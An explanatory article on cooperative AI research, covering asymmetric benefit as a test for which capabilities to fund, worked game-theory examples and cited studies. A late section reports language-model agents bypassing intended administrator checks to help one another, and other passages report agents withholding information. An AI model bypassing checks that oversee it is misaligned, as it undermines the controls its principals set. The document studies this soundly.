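# Asymmetric benefit as a test for which cooperative AI capabilities to promote

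## Why cooperative AI research needed a way to choose among capabilities

Cooperative AI research studies how AI systems, and the people and organisations they act for, can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. Much of it concerns AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals over many steps and increasingly have to deal with other people's agents. To cooperate well, an agent has to predict what a partner will do, get the partner to believe what it says, and make agreements that hold. Most of these skills are just as useful to an agent trying to cheat or threaten its partner. Asymmetric benefit is a proposed test for choosing among them. A capability passes if it helps agents that cooperate more than it helps agents that exploit cooperation. Under the proposal, researchers should promote the capabilities that pass and be wary of the rest.

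The idea goes back to Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), who set out the field's agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* and called such capabilities "cooperation-biased".

### Cooperation when interests differ

A small game illustrates the problem. Two agents can each help the other or decline. Helping lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

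| | Second agent helps | Second agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **First agent declines** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent gets 1 more by declining, whatever the other does. If both decline for this reason, they get 0 each instead of the 2 each they would have got if neither had declined. This is the donation game, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues print the same game with payoffs half as large.

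They sort such situations by how far the agents' payoffs move together. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one agent's payoff also raises the other's, while under pure conflict it lowers the other's. Mixed-motive interactions cover the wide range in between. The donation game is one of them, because both agents prefer mutual help to mutual refusal, yet each would rather receive than give. A small change can push the game to either extreme. If one company owns both agents and cares only about the sum of their payoffs, each act of help adds 2 to the sum, and neither agent has a reason to hold back. If instead each agent cares only about finishing ahead of the other, helping puts the helper 4 further behind, and the agents can't both gain by cooperating.

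Pure conflict is rare. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives at least two of the three something to gain by working together. Yet many of the most famous successes in AI research had come in games of pure conflict, such as chess, go, StarCraft and two-player poker. Dafoe and colleagues counted citations and found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on games of conflicting interest, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

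Mixed-motive cases have become more pressing since then. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, issued a funding call with Google DeepMind and others, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. The funders observed that most groups of AI agents still work for a single actor, which is close to the one-owner version of the game, but that agents deployed by different parties have begun to interact on shared infrastructure. Cecilia Elena Tilli described the same shift in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* in November 2025. She added that norms, laws and inherited dispositions limit cooperation failures in human societies, and that AI agents mostly lack equivalents so far.

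Making every agent loyal to its owner would not solve this. If two loyal agents play the donation game, each maximising its own owner's payoff, both owners still get 0. Dafoe and colleagues therefore distinguish the "vertical" problem of getting a machine to do what its principal wants from the "horizontal" problem between several principals whose wishes all count. AI alignment research addresses the vertical problem, while cooperative AI research mostly addresses the horizontal one.

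A cooperator seeks joint gains and contributes its share, usually on condition that others do too. An exploiter benefits from others' cooperation without reciprocating, or extracts gains by deceit or threat. In the donation game, the exploiter collects 3 and gives nothing, perhaps after promising to help.

A cooperator and an exploiter may be equally skilled. Researchers distinguish an agent's capabilities, what it is able to do, from its propensities, what it tends to do. Tilli's example is deception, since an agent may be able to deceive but have no tendency to do so. Choosing which capabilities to promote is difficult because cooperators and exploiters differ in propensity, and either can acquire the same capability. More cooperativeness is also not always better. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) rates cooperativeness on a scale from −3, an extreme refusal to collaborate,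 to +3, an extreme over-readiness to collaborate. It treats both extremes as biases that lead to wrong decisions, and its definition excludes errors caused by limited capability. In the donation game, an agent at +3 would presumably keep giving up 1 to help a partner that never helps in return.

### Four groups of capability

Dafoe and colleagues divide what cooperation requires into four groups: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They use simple games to show where each group stops being enough and the next is needed.

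Understanding means taking proper account of the consequences of actions, how other agents will behave, and the beliefs and preferences behind that behaviour. For example, suppose two researchers are each choosing a problem to work on. One strongly prefers a particular problem and would like company, while the other is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If the second researcher doesn't know what the first prefers, they may well choose different problems, leaving both worse off. Knowing the first researcher's preference would be enough for the second to choose the same problem.

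Knowing all the payoffs is not enough in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but one who tries it alone does badly. Both may still settle for hares because neither is sure what the other will do. Communication solves this, because a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed has every reason to follow through. Communication helps less as interests diverge. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One driver can say they will go straight, but the other can pretend not to have heard.

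Commitment, the ability to make credible promises or threats, can help when missing information is not the problem. In the donation game, both agents already know everything relevant, but each does better by declining to help, whatever they say to each other. An unconditional promise does not change this. If the first agent binds itself to help regardless, the second gets 3 by declining and only 2 by helping, so it declines. If the first agent instead binds itself to help if and only if the second does, the second gets 2 by helping and 0 by declining, so it helps. Agents can make such commitments through contracts, sunk costs, or a reputation that they would lose by cheating.

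Institutions are the rules around the agents. They range from conventions, such as driving on one side of the road, to norms that people back with informal sanctions, to courts and constitutions. They can change the game itself. For example, a rule that fines every refusal more than 1 makes helping the better choice. Repetition can also make helping the better choice. Suppose the two agents may meet again, and one of them plays tit-for-tat, helping first and then copying its partner's last move. By declining, the partner saves 1 today but loses 3 at the next meeting, so helping is better whenever the chance of another meeting is above one in three.

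### The same skills in the service of coercion

Each of these groups of capabilities can also be used to harm others, as Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge. They define coercion as trying to get something from another party through threats or force, and a coercer benefits from understanding its target's weaknesses. An agent that learns to communicate where interests conflict has to learn to send messages that others believe are honest, and a liar needs the same skill. Understanding how institutions work can help someone promote obedience or make an institution serve a narrow set of interests.

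Commitment is perhaps the clearest case. Suppose an agent can bind itself to destroy 2 units of its partner's property unless the partner helps, even though carrying out the threat would leave the agent worse off too. The partner helps, because it loses 1 by helping and would lose 2 by refusing. The threatener gains 3 and loses nothing, while the partner ends at −1, worse off than if the two had never met. The threat uses the same device that made cooperation possible in the donation game above, a binding policy that depends on what the other side does.

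Researchers can't solve the problem just by avoiding anything coercive, because cooperation often depends on coercion. Punishment sustains many cooperative arrangements, and a legal contract works by letting each party submit in advance to a penalty for breach. Dafoe and colleagues also point out that competition between groups has been a major driver of cooperative skill, so an agent trained that way may well learn competitive skills along with cooperative ones. Cooperation can also harm outsiders even when it goes exactly as the participants intend, as when firms coordinate their prices or criminals trade through a reputation system.

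Dafoe and colleagues hypothesised that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. They also asked whether researchers could identify capabilities that are "disproportionately useful" for cooperation as opposed to coercion. They suggested skill in cheap talk, meaning messages that bind no one and don't directly affect payoffs, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't help it. Other candidates were trusted mediators, reputation systems, and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed. They wondered, too, whether commitments that need several parties' consent, such as contracts, might favour cooperation more than commitments that one party can make alone, such as the threat in the last example. They gave each of these conjectures a sentence or so of argument and tested none of them.

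### From a question to a funding principle

People had already asked a similar question about technology in general. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which meant hastening technologies that reduce risk and holding back those that increase it. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress* entry, he meant this as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole. *Differential technology development* (2022), by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues including Dafoe, took low-emission technology as a model because the relative timing of inventions can limit the damage from climate change. The same reasoning can apply within AI. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* recommends restricting the most dangerous capabilities while encouraging helpful ones, such as AI that finds trades and treaties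 that benefit all sides. On this view, a country would benefit from such a system even if its rival had one too. This is unusual for a strategic technology, and close to what a capability with asymmetric benefit would need.

Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin brought the two lines of thought together in *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation seminar on 10 March 2022. Clifton was a research analyst at the Foundation, and both speakers had ties to the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Clifton worked on how AI systems might come into conflict. They argued that skills central to cooperation can lower social welfare, because understanding others makes it easier to manipulate them, and an agent that can commit to peace can also commit to a threat. They concluded that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that robustly raise welfare, an approach they called differential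 progress on cooperative intelligence. They acknowledged that nobody can tell whether such progress is happening without a rigorous definition of cooperative intelligence and a way to measure it, and that their work on both was at an early stage.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a commitment of $15 million, adopted the idea as a principle for its grants. It wants significant progress on capabilities that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to progress on dual-use capabilities, which can also be used to deceive, manipulate or disempower other agents. This criterion differs slightly from that of Dafoe and colleagues, who contrasted cooperation with coercion, because it looks at social welfare, the total payoff of everyone affected. A skill that only helps hold a price-fixing ring together may involve no coercion, but it still fails the welfare test.

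### Second thoughts about dual use

The principle assumes that some capabilities are not dual-use, or are much less so than others. The Foundation has since come to doubt this. *Back-fire Risks*, a chapter of its introductory course, says that essentially all capabilities that give an agent influence over others are dual-use, including commitment, theory of mind (the ability to reason about what others think and feel) and sanctioning, which norms need in order to work. An AI system with bad goals would be much more dangerous if it had strong influence over others, so the chapter advises great care in advancing such capabilities while alignment remains unsolved. It explains differential development with the example of cars and seat belts, where the number of road deaths depends on which arrives first. But the importance of seat belts might have been hard to see before the first crashes, and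 the question of what the equivalent would be for cooperative AI "does not yet have a clear answer".

If nearly every capability is dual-use, the label is little help in deciding what to fund. Capabilities can still differ in how much they benefit cooperators and how much they benefit exploiters, so a funder has to compare the two.

A different response is to study these capabilities instead of trying to advance them. A member of the Foundation's staff took this position in a personal post, *Cooperative AI*, recalling that the founding paper's list of capabilities had sounded dangerous on first reading. The post accepts that they are dangerous, but argues that they are emerging outside the field anyway and that the field's job is to understand them and work out how to promote beneficial uses and suppress harmful ones. This argument is more convincing for general skills, such as modelling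 other people's beliefs, which commercial developers have their own reasons to improve. It is weaker for something as specialised as a commitment device between agents, because cooperative AI researchers could well be the first to build one.

In its 2024 strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation said it sought to "control" cooperation between AI systems, and explained that it had avoided the word "encourage" because such cooperation might sometimes be undesirable. In December 2024, in *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025*, it made the evaluation of capabilities and of propensities its two highest priorities. The first area, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, includes research on whether, and how far, the differential development of beneficial cooperative capabilities is possible, which the original principle had assumed. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025)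 reported a grant of 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of the capabilities that enable coercion by AI, some of which are also needed for cooperation.

The funders made this limit clearer in their 2026 joint call. Under *Out-of-Scope Topics*, they list work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, "including their general cooperative capabilities", unless it has a clear safety motivation. They will not fund work whose main contribution is a better-performing system, with safety analysis added afterwards, however the applicants frame it.

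## What it means for a capability to favour cooperators

A funder has to decide what to measure before comparing what a capability does for cooperators with what it does for exploiters. "Helps cooperators more" has at least four plausible meanings, and a capability can satisfy one without satisfying the others.

In a population of cooperators and exploiters, C is a cooperator's average payoff and E is an exploiter's. Two numbers in brackets after a symbol show whether cooperators and exploiters, in that order, have the capability (1) or lack it (0). For example, C(1, 0) is a cooperator's average payoff when all the cooperators have the capability and none of the exploiters do. W is social welfare, and s is the eventual share of cooperators if members of the population tend to copy whoever is doing well.

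| Test | A capability passes if |
|---|---|
| Gain | C(1, 0) − C(0, 0) > E(0, 1) − E(0, 0) |
| Gap | C(1, 1) − E(1, 1) > C(0, 0) − E(0, 0) |
| Welfare | W(1, 1) > W(0, 0) |
| Share | s(1, 1) > s(0, 0) |

The gain test compares how much each side would benefit if it alone had the capability. Dafoe and colleagues asked a similar question about how useful a capability is for cooperation compared with coercion. In the gap test, everyone gets the capability at once, and the capability passes if cooperators catch up or pull further ahead. This test suits published research, which both sides can use.

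The welfare test is the Cooperative AI Foundation's criterion, except that the Foundation also wants welfare to increase in a wide range of environments. The welfare measure W has to include the costs of using the capability. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) add up everyone's payoffs and subtract what an outside institution spends on rewards or punishments.

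The share test comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread. Han and colleagues use a standard rule for copying, in which an agent with payoff f copies the strategy of a randomly chosen agent with payoff g with probability 1/(1 + e^(β(f − g))). If β is 0, this probability is 1/2 whatever the payoffs, and if β is large, agents almost always copy someone with a higher payoff. With AI agents, developers might do the copying by adopting the designs with the highest payoffs.

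### A worked example: recognising cooperators

In the donation game from the previous section, an agent that helps loses 1 and the other agent gains 3. Suppose half of a large population are exploiters, who never help. The other half are cooperators, who help only those they judge to be cooperators, and they judge correctly with probability q. Agents meet at random.

Half of a cooperator's meetings are with other cooperators. In these it pays 1 with probability q and receives 3 with probability q, which is worth 2q on average. In the other half it meets an exploiter, takes it for a cooperator with probability 1 − q, and pays 1 for nothing. So

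C = ½ × 2q − ½ × (1 − q) = (3q − 1)/2.

An exploiter earns something only when it meets a cooperator who misjudges it, so

E = ½ × 3(1 − q) = 3(1 − q)/2.

If cooperators are only guessing (q = 0.5), they average 0.25 and exploiters average 0.75. At q = 0.9, cooperators average 0.85 and exploiters 0.15. The averages are equal when 3q − 1 = 3 − 3q, or q = 2/3. More generally, if helping gives the recipient b and takes k from the helper, cooperators do better than exploiters when q is above (b + k)/2b. When k is very small compared with b, judgement barely better than guessing is enough, but as k approaches b, cooperators need to be right almost every time. That accuracy is unlikely, and *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) treats exact recognition as a limiting case that is not typical in biology.

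An improvement from 0.5 to 0.9 passes the gain test. Cooperators gain 0.60, while exploiters have no use for the skill in this game because they never help anyone. The improvement also passes the gap test, since cooperators go from 0.50 behind exploiters to 0.70 ahead.

It also passes the share test if cooperators start at half the population, but the result depends on that starting share. At q = 0.5, cooperators trail exploiters by 0.50 whatever their share of the population. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) derives the same kind of fixed disadvantage for cooperators who help everyone. When q is above 0.6, cooperators do better than exploiters if their share exceeds (1 − q)/(4q − 2). At q = 0.9 this threshold is 1/16, so cooperators would die out if they started at 5% of the population and take over if they started at 10%.

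Surprisingly, better recognition does not improve welfare here, as the population's average payoff is 0.50 at both q = 0.5 and q = 0.9. Every act of help adds 2 to the total, whoever receives it, and better recognition only redirects help from exploiters to cooperators. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) points out that a population's efficiency in the donation game is its rate of cooperation. If cooperators are in the minority, better recognition lowers welfare at first, because the exploiters they stop helping outnumber the cooperators they start helping. The benefit comes later, if the share of cooperators grows. At q = 0.9, a population made up entirely of cooperators averages 1.8, while one made up entirely of exploiters gets 0. The welfare test therefore needs a time horizon, because the answer can depend on it.

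The gain test also has a limitation, which is that a single cooperator earns nothing extra by improving its judgement to 0.9 while the others keep guessing. It still helps half of the agents it meets, and whether it receives help depends on the others' judgement. Cooperators get the 0.60 only when they have the skill in general, so in this game no developer would have a selfish reason to build it first.

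### When exploiters pick their victims

So far exploiters have accepted whoever came along. Suppose they can use the same skill to choose whom to approach, so that an exploiter finds a cooperator with probability q instead of one half. Cooperators still meet each other as often as before.

An exploiter now has to find a cooperator, with probability q, and then fool it, with probability 1 − q, so E = 3q(1 − q). Each cooperator faces q exploiters on average, instead of half of one, so C = q − q(1 − q) = q². The order now reverses at q = 3/4 instead of 2/3, so cooperators need to be slightly better judges than before.

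The next table shows the average payoffs when some agents judge with 90% accuracy and the rest guess.

| Who has the skill | Cooperator | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Cooperators only | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Exploiters only | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| Everybody | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The skill now fails the gain test, because each side gains exactly 0.60 from having it alone. It easily passes the gap test, because cooperators move from 0.50 behind to 0.54 ahead. Finding victims is of little use to an exploiter when nine out of ten refuse to help. However, if exploiters get the skill first, cooperators are left with almost nothing in the meantime.

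Welfare is again a poor guide to whether a skill favours cooperators. The average payoff is highest, at 0.70, when only exploiters have the skill, because they trick cooperators into helping more often and each act of help still adds 2 to the total payoff.

These results assume that exploiters can't change how they look. In *Simulations of assortative matching*, agents of both types can recognise others to some degree, and two agents interact only if both agree. The chance of identifying an agent correctly also depends on how strongly it signals its type, and exploiters have a reason to invest in camouflage. A better detector may therefore raise q by less than its designers expect.

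### Where the tests disagree

The tests can disagree even in a simple game. Suppose a skill adds 2 to every cooperator's payoff and 3 to every exploiter's. It fails the gain and gap tests, but everyone is better off, so welfare rises. If cooperators were 0.5 ahead before, however, they are now 0.5 behind, and agents will start to copy the exploiters. Where exploiters depend on cooperators for their payoffs, the increase in welfare may not last.

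A capability can also pass the gain and gap tests while leaving everyone worse off, for example by reducing each cooperator's payoff by 1 and each exploiter's by 3. Punishment, the most closely studied case, can work this way.

Han and colleagues simulated populations of 50 agents in a game where helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Some cooperators could give up 1 more either to punish a partner who had refused to help or to reward one who had helped. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, especially when each punishment did a lot of damage. But reward led to higher welfare in most cases, and welfare usually fell as punishment became more powerful. For example, when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2, a total of 1. If the cooperator then gives up 1 more to reduce the defector's payoff by 3, the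 total falls to −3.

Part of reward's advantage comes from the model's assumption that rewards create value. A reward takes 1 unit from the giver and gives the recipient 3, a net gain of 2, so rewarding is effectively a second donation game. In real life many rewards are plain transfers, which create nothing by themselves. The result for punishment doesn't depend on this assumption, because punishment destroys value unless it changes behaviour enough to make up for the loss.

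Han and colleagues also studied outside institutions that reward or punish agents. Reward and punishment led to the same level of cooperation when they were equally cost-effective, but punishment produced positive welfare only if it took more than 2 units from a defector for each unit spent. Even at 3 units for each unit spent, welfare peaked with about 80% of agents cooperating. For an inefficient reward system, which delivered only 0.7 units for each unit spent, welfare peaked at about 50% cooperation. Raising cooperation beyond these levels cost more than it was worth. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) likewise reports cases where the policy that maximises cooperation is not the best one for welfare, and the review *Cooperation versus social welfare* (2025) traces the same problem to hidden costs across many mechanisms.

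Altruists can make a population worse off even without costly incentives, and *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (2024) gives conditions under which this happens. It includes games in which two agents who choose differently earn more in total than the average of a cooperating pair's total and a defecting pair's total. Welfare in such games can be highest when only some agents cooperate, so a capability that gets everyone to cooperate may do harm.

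High welfare can also be fragile. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) introduced a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can do well by disarming instead of conquering each other. Most of the language-model agents reached high welfare by disarming together, but they were highly exploitable. Measuring only their welfare would have missed this, because it shows up when another player tries to take advantage of them. Welfare can also depend on group size. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), selfish strategies came to dominate in groups of 64 and welfare collapsed in all three games, while in groups of 4, collective strategies persisted better in two of the three.

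All of these comparisons assume that a capability leaves an agent's disposition unchanged, but some capabilities may change it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that language models with stronger reasoning cooperated less in public goods games, where each agent decides how much to contribute to a benefit that all share. If reasoning turns cooperators into free-riders, it could reduce the number of cooperators even while helping every one who remains. More capable agents are also not necessarily more willing to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave language-model agents tasks in which they lost nothing by sharing information and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Some models reached about 80% of the best possible performance and others stayed below 20%, and capability did not predict which models did well. Some of the failures occurred because agents withheld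 or delayed information they could have sent.

The gap test is probably the best of the four as a working definition of asymmetric benefit. Unlike the gain test, it accounts for exploiters getting the capability too, and evaluators can apply it without predicting how a whole population will evolve. A capability can pass the test even if it makes everyone worse off, so evaluators need to check welfare separately, over a period long enough for agents to change their behaviour.

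### Who counts as an exploiter

The results of all these tests except welfare depend on which agents count as exploiters. In philosophy, calling someone an exploiter usually implies a moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, and contrasts this with a chess player who exploits a weak defence and does nothing wrong. Vrousalis (2018), in *Exploitation*, starts from a more neutral formula: A exploits B if A benefits from a social relationship with B by taking advantage of B. Philosophers disagree about what "taking advantage" involves.

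The definition in the previous section is narrower because it covers only agents that don't reciprocate or that use deceit or threats. This makes it possible to classify most agents by their behaviour without first agreeing on a theory of fairness, although some are still hard to classify.

Consider an agent that cooperates with some partners and exploits others, such as a member of a fraud ring who is honest with the rest of the ring. In biology, Ghoul, Griffin and West's *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating* classifies cheats partly by whether they can cooperate and whether they deceive, and distinguishes organisms that can only cheat from those that cheat some of the time. For an agent that cheats only some of the time, it makes more sense to classify each relationship than the agent as a whole. If better record-keeping earns the fraudster 1 more from dealings inside the ring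 and 2 more from victims outside it, the 1 counts as a gain to cooperators and the 2 as a gain to exploiters. The share test is harder to adapt, because others who copy a successful agent copy both its cooperation and its exploitation.

A hard bargainer can still be a cooperator on the narrow definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a television that its owner would sell for $50 or more and a buyer would purchase for up to $100. At $75, each gains $25. A buyer who holds out for $55 gains $45 and leaves the seller only $5, but still qualifies as a cooperator because they pay the agreed price and leave the seller better off than with no sale. If the buyer lies about having found the same television elsewhere for $55, they become an exploiter, because their gain comes from deceit. Threatening to walk away is different from threatening to smash the television,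 because walking away only returns the seller to where they started.

This leaves out much of what philosophers mean by exploitation. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lost hiker pays $1,000 for water in the desert. The hiker is better off than without the sale, but worse off than at a fair price. Vrousalis gives a numerical example. Two people earn 5 each from common land. One of them encloses it and hires the other on terms that give the owner 100 and the worker 6, although they could have had 53 each. Both are better off than before, and the worker may well have consented, yet the deal looks exploitative. The total is 106 either way, so the welfare test doesn't distinguish the two outcomes. Evaluators would miss a capability that reliably turned equal splits into deals like this one unless they also looked at how the parties divide the gains.

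The hardest case is a partner who takes more than its share but is still worth dealing with, such as an extortioner in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An extortioner cooperates often enough that its partner does best by always cooperating, but it cooperates less often than the partner and so earns more. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, two extortionate and two generous. Each extortionate program earned more than its human partners. But people cooperated in only 34% of rounds against the extortionate programs, compared with 68% against the generous ones, so the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. People gave up their own money to avoid rewarding extortion. They may have less choice when the other side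 has more power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players in the stronger position earned 27.1 cents by extortion and 22.1 without it, while their partners' earnings fell from 22.1 to 16.1.

The extortioner and the hard bargainer both take the larger share and leave their partner with a reason to continue, but they get that share in different ways. The bargainer states a price and keeps to the deal. The more extortionate of the two programs never cooperated in the first round, and it defected almost a third of the time after a round in which both sides had cooperated. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, call a strategy "nice" if it is never the first to defect, and observe that a nice strategy never seeks to exploit the other player. By this standard, only the extortioner is an exploiter. The standard has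 to apply to an agent's policy rather than to single acts, because the cooperators in the recognition example sometimes turn each other away by mistake.

### Dual-use, Pareto-improving and safe

Asymmetric benefit depends on how much a capability helps each side, which the label "dual-use" doesn't specify. Recognition is dual-use if exploiters can use it to pick victims, but in the example above it still helped cooperators more than exploiters. The label also doesn't separate desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones, and the Cooperative AI Foundation is particularly interested in funding definitions and metrics that do.

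A change is Pareto-improving if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The skill that adds 2 to cooperators and 3 to exploiters is Pareto-improving but fails the gap test. Better recognition passes that test, but it isn't Pareto-improving because it makes exploiters worse off, which most people would not mind. Whether a change is Pareto-improving also depends on who is counted. A price-fixing agreement benefits every firm that signs it but harms their customers. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents, warns that agents who cooperate with each other while disregarding everyone else can lower overall welfare.

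Safety involves more than the contest between cooperators and exploiters. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies agents that act on behalf of human principals and distinguishes control from cooperation, roughly the vertical and horizontal problems in the previous section. Either can fail because of conflicting goals or a lack of capability, and the principals generally need to solve all four problems to get good outcomes. A capability with asymmetric benefit addresses at most part of the cooperation problem. If the agents' goals differ from those of their principals, helping the agents cooperate may make matters worse.

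Even well-meaning cooperation can be unsafe. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents had instructions to send their requests only to administrators. The agents making requests followed this rule, but the agents that controlled the resources still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel. Telling agents to complete only their own task worked better than telling them where to send requests. The intended checks failed without an exploiter because agents bypassed them to help each other.

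## The argument that cooperative skill does more good than harm

If better cooperation nearly always did more good than harm, funders would have little need to compare capabilities one by one. Dafoe and colleagues come close to this view. They hypothesize that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to raise welfare on balance, even counting the harm that cooperators do to outsiders and the coercive skills that improve along the way.

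The argument rests on two theoretical claims and a historical one. The first is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a second-order effect. The second is that gains in coercive skill mostly cancel out when both sides make them, while gains in cooperative skill add up or even reinforce one another. The historical claim is that large cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than small parasitic ones in biological evolution and human history.

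### Harm to outsiders

A second-order, or indirect, effect can still be large. If five smugglers each gain 1 by working together and 100 other people each lose 0.1, the smugglers gain 5 in total and the others lose 10. Dafoe and colleagues mention criminal networks and also rent-seeking, which means working to transfer wealth from others instead of creating it. A transfer adds nothing to total welfare and the effort uses resources, so better cooperation among rent-seekers lowers the total.

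The argument therefore depends on what share of cooperation is productive. Suppose a productive deal creates 3 for the parties, while a predatory deal takes 3 from outsiders and uses up 1 in the process, for a net loss of 1. If better cooperative skills lead to more deals of both kinds, welfare rises as long as more than a quarter of the new deals are productive. That condition is easy to meet in an economy where most deals are ordinary trade. But some predators destroy much more than they take, like thieves who strip copper from power lines. If outsiders lose 9 when predators take 3, the net loss is 7, and more than 70% of the new deals have to be productive for welfare to rise.

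Bribery is a harder case because the people involved often belong to the larger group that it harms. The official and the person paying the bribe both gain, so they are cooperating. *Corruption, cooperation, and the evolution of prosocial institutions* describes corruption as a competition between different scales of cooperation, and Nautilus quotes the researcher Michael Muthukrishna as saying that the smaller scale undermines the larger one. *Corrupting cooperation and how anti-corruption strategies may backfire* (Muthukrishna, Francois and colleagues, 2017) found that the possibility of corruption reduced the provision of a public good by 25%.

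Cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, but agents that are able to cooperate may not do so. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, some language models failed to cooperate in information-sharing tasks. The tasks were designed to make cooperation as easy as possible, so the paper predicts that such failures will be more common in practice.

### Whether coercive skills cancel out

Dafoe and colleagues compare coercive skill to skill at chess, where the balance between two players doesn't shift much if both train. They think the comparison applies best to coercion that only moves wealth from one agent to another.

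Economists often study such conflicts with a model that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Two parties compete for a prize worth V, and they spend x and y on trying to win it, for example on lawyers or lobbying. The first party wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r measures how much spending affects who wins. If r is 0, the winner is random, and the higher r is, the more it helps to outspend the other side. Both parties lose what they spend, whoever wins.

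The first party's average payoff is V × x^r/(x^r + y^r) − x. The party keeps increasing its spending until one more unit would add only one unit to its expected winnings. The parties are identical, so in equilibrium they spend the same amount. When x = y, one more unit of spending adds rV/(4x) to expected winnings, and setting this equal to 1 gives x = rV/4. If the prize is 100 and r is 1, each party spends 25, wins half the time and gains 25 on average.

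Now suppose a new skill doubles the effect of everything both parties spend. The doubling cancels out in the formula for the probability of winning, so each party still spends 25 and wins half the time. A skill that lowers the cost of effort also leaves spending and the odds unchanged. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón derives an effort of rV/(4c) for each of two parties when a unit of effort costs c. If c halves, both parties make twice the effort for the same total cost. Dafoe and colleagues are right about skills like these, although the contest is still wasteful, because the parties would have kept 50 each if they had split the prize.

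But a skill can also make the contest more decisive. The next table shows what happens as r rises, with a prize of 100.

| r | Chance of winning for a party that spends twice as much as the other | Spending by each party in equilibrium | Average payoff to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 67% | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 80% | 50 | 0 |

Here both parties get better at competing, and both end up worse off. Ewerhart (2015) notes in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests* that the formula rV/4 holds until r reaches 2. Above 2, there is no equilibrium in which each party spends a fixed amount, but there is one in which both choose their spending at random and together spend, on average, as much as the prize is worth.

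For example, two lobbyists might be competing to influence a minister's decision. If both learn to write twice as fast, they will probably just send twice as many briefings. If both learn exactly which arguments sway this minister, the outcome will depend less on luck and more on effort, so both will have a reason to work harder. Better AI tools for persuasion could plausibly have either effect, and the comparison with chess doesn't show which.

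Coercive skills can also increase waste by bringing more parties into a contest. In Corchón's version with n identical parties, total spending is r(n − 1)V/n. With V = 100 and r = 1, total spending rises from 50 with two parties to 90 with ten.

Cooperation may reduce spending on contests by making productive work pay better. If r is 1, each of n parties competing for a prize V ends up with V/n² on average. If productive work pays 4, people will join a contest for a prize of 100 until there are five contestants, who together spend 80. If better cooperation raises the pay for productive work to 25, only two contestants remain, and they spend 50 in total. This supports the hypothesis, but a richer economy may also offer larger prizes. If the prize grows in proportion to pay, from 100 to 625, there are still five contestants, and they spend 500.

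The other half of the argument, that cooperative skills reinforce one another, is stronger. In the recognition example from the previous section, a cooperator gained nothing by improving its own judgement alone but gained a lot when all the cooperators improved. Dafoe and colleagues infer that agents have an interest in helping others become better cooperators. Agents have no similar interest in improving an opponent's coercive skills.

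### Destructive conflict and deterrence

Some coercive skills destroy wealth instead of transferring it. Dafoe and colleagues reply that these skills often cancel out too, through deterrence. Their example is nuclear weapons, which have made the leaders who have them much more cautious about attacking each other, and so have not led to more destruction.

Mutual threats can even be useful. In the donation game, an agent that could bind itself to destroy 2 units of its partner's property got the partner's help without helping in return. If both agents can make this threat, both help, and each gets 2 instead of 0. This works because each agent demands help, which creates value. If each demanded a payment of 1 instead, the payments would cancel out, and the agents would risk a destructive mistake without gaining anything.

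Deterrence also has to reduce the frequency of conflict by a larger factor than it increases the damage. A conflict that does 1 unit of damage and has a 10% chance of happening each year does 0.1 units of damage a year on average. If weapons become 100 times as destructive and the chance falls to 0.5%, the average damage rises to 0.5 units a year, even though conflict is 20 times rarer.

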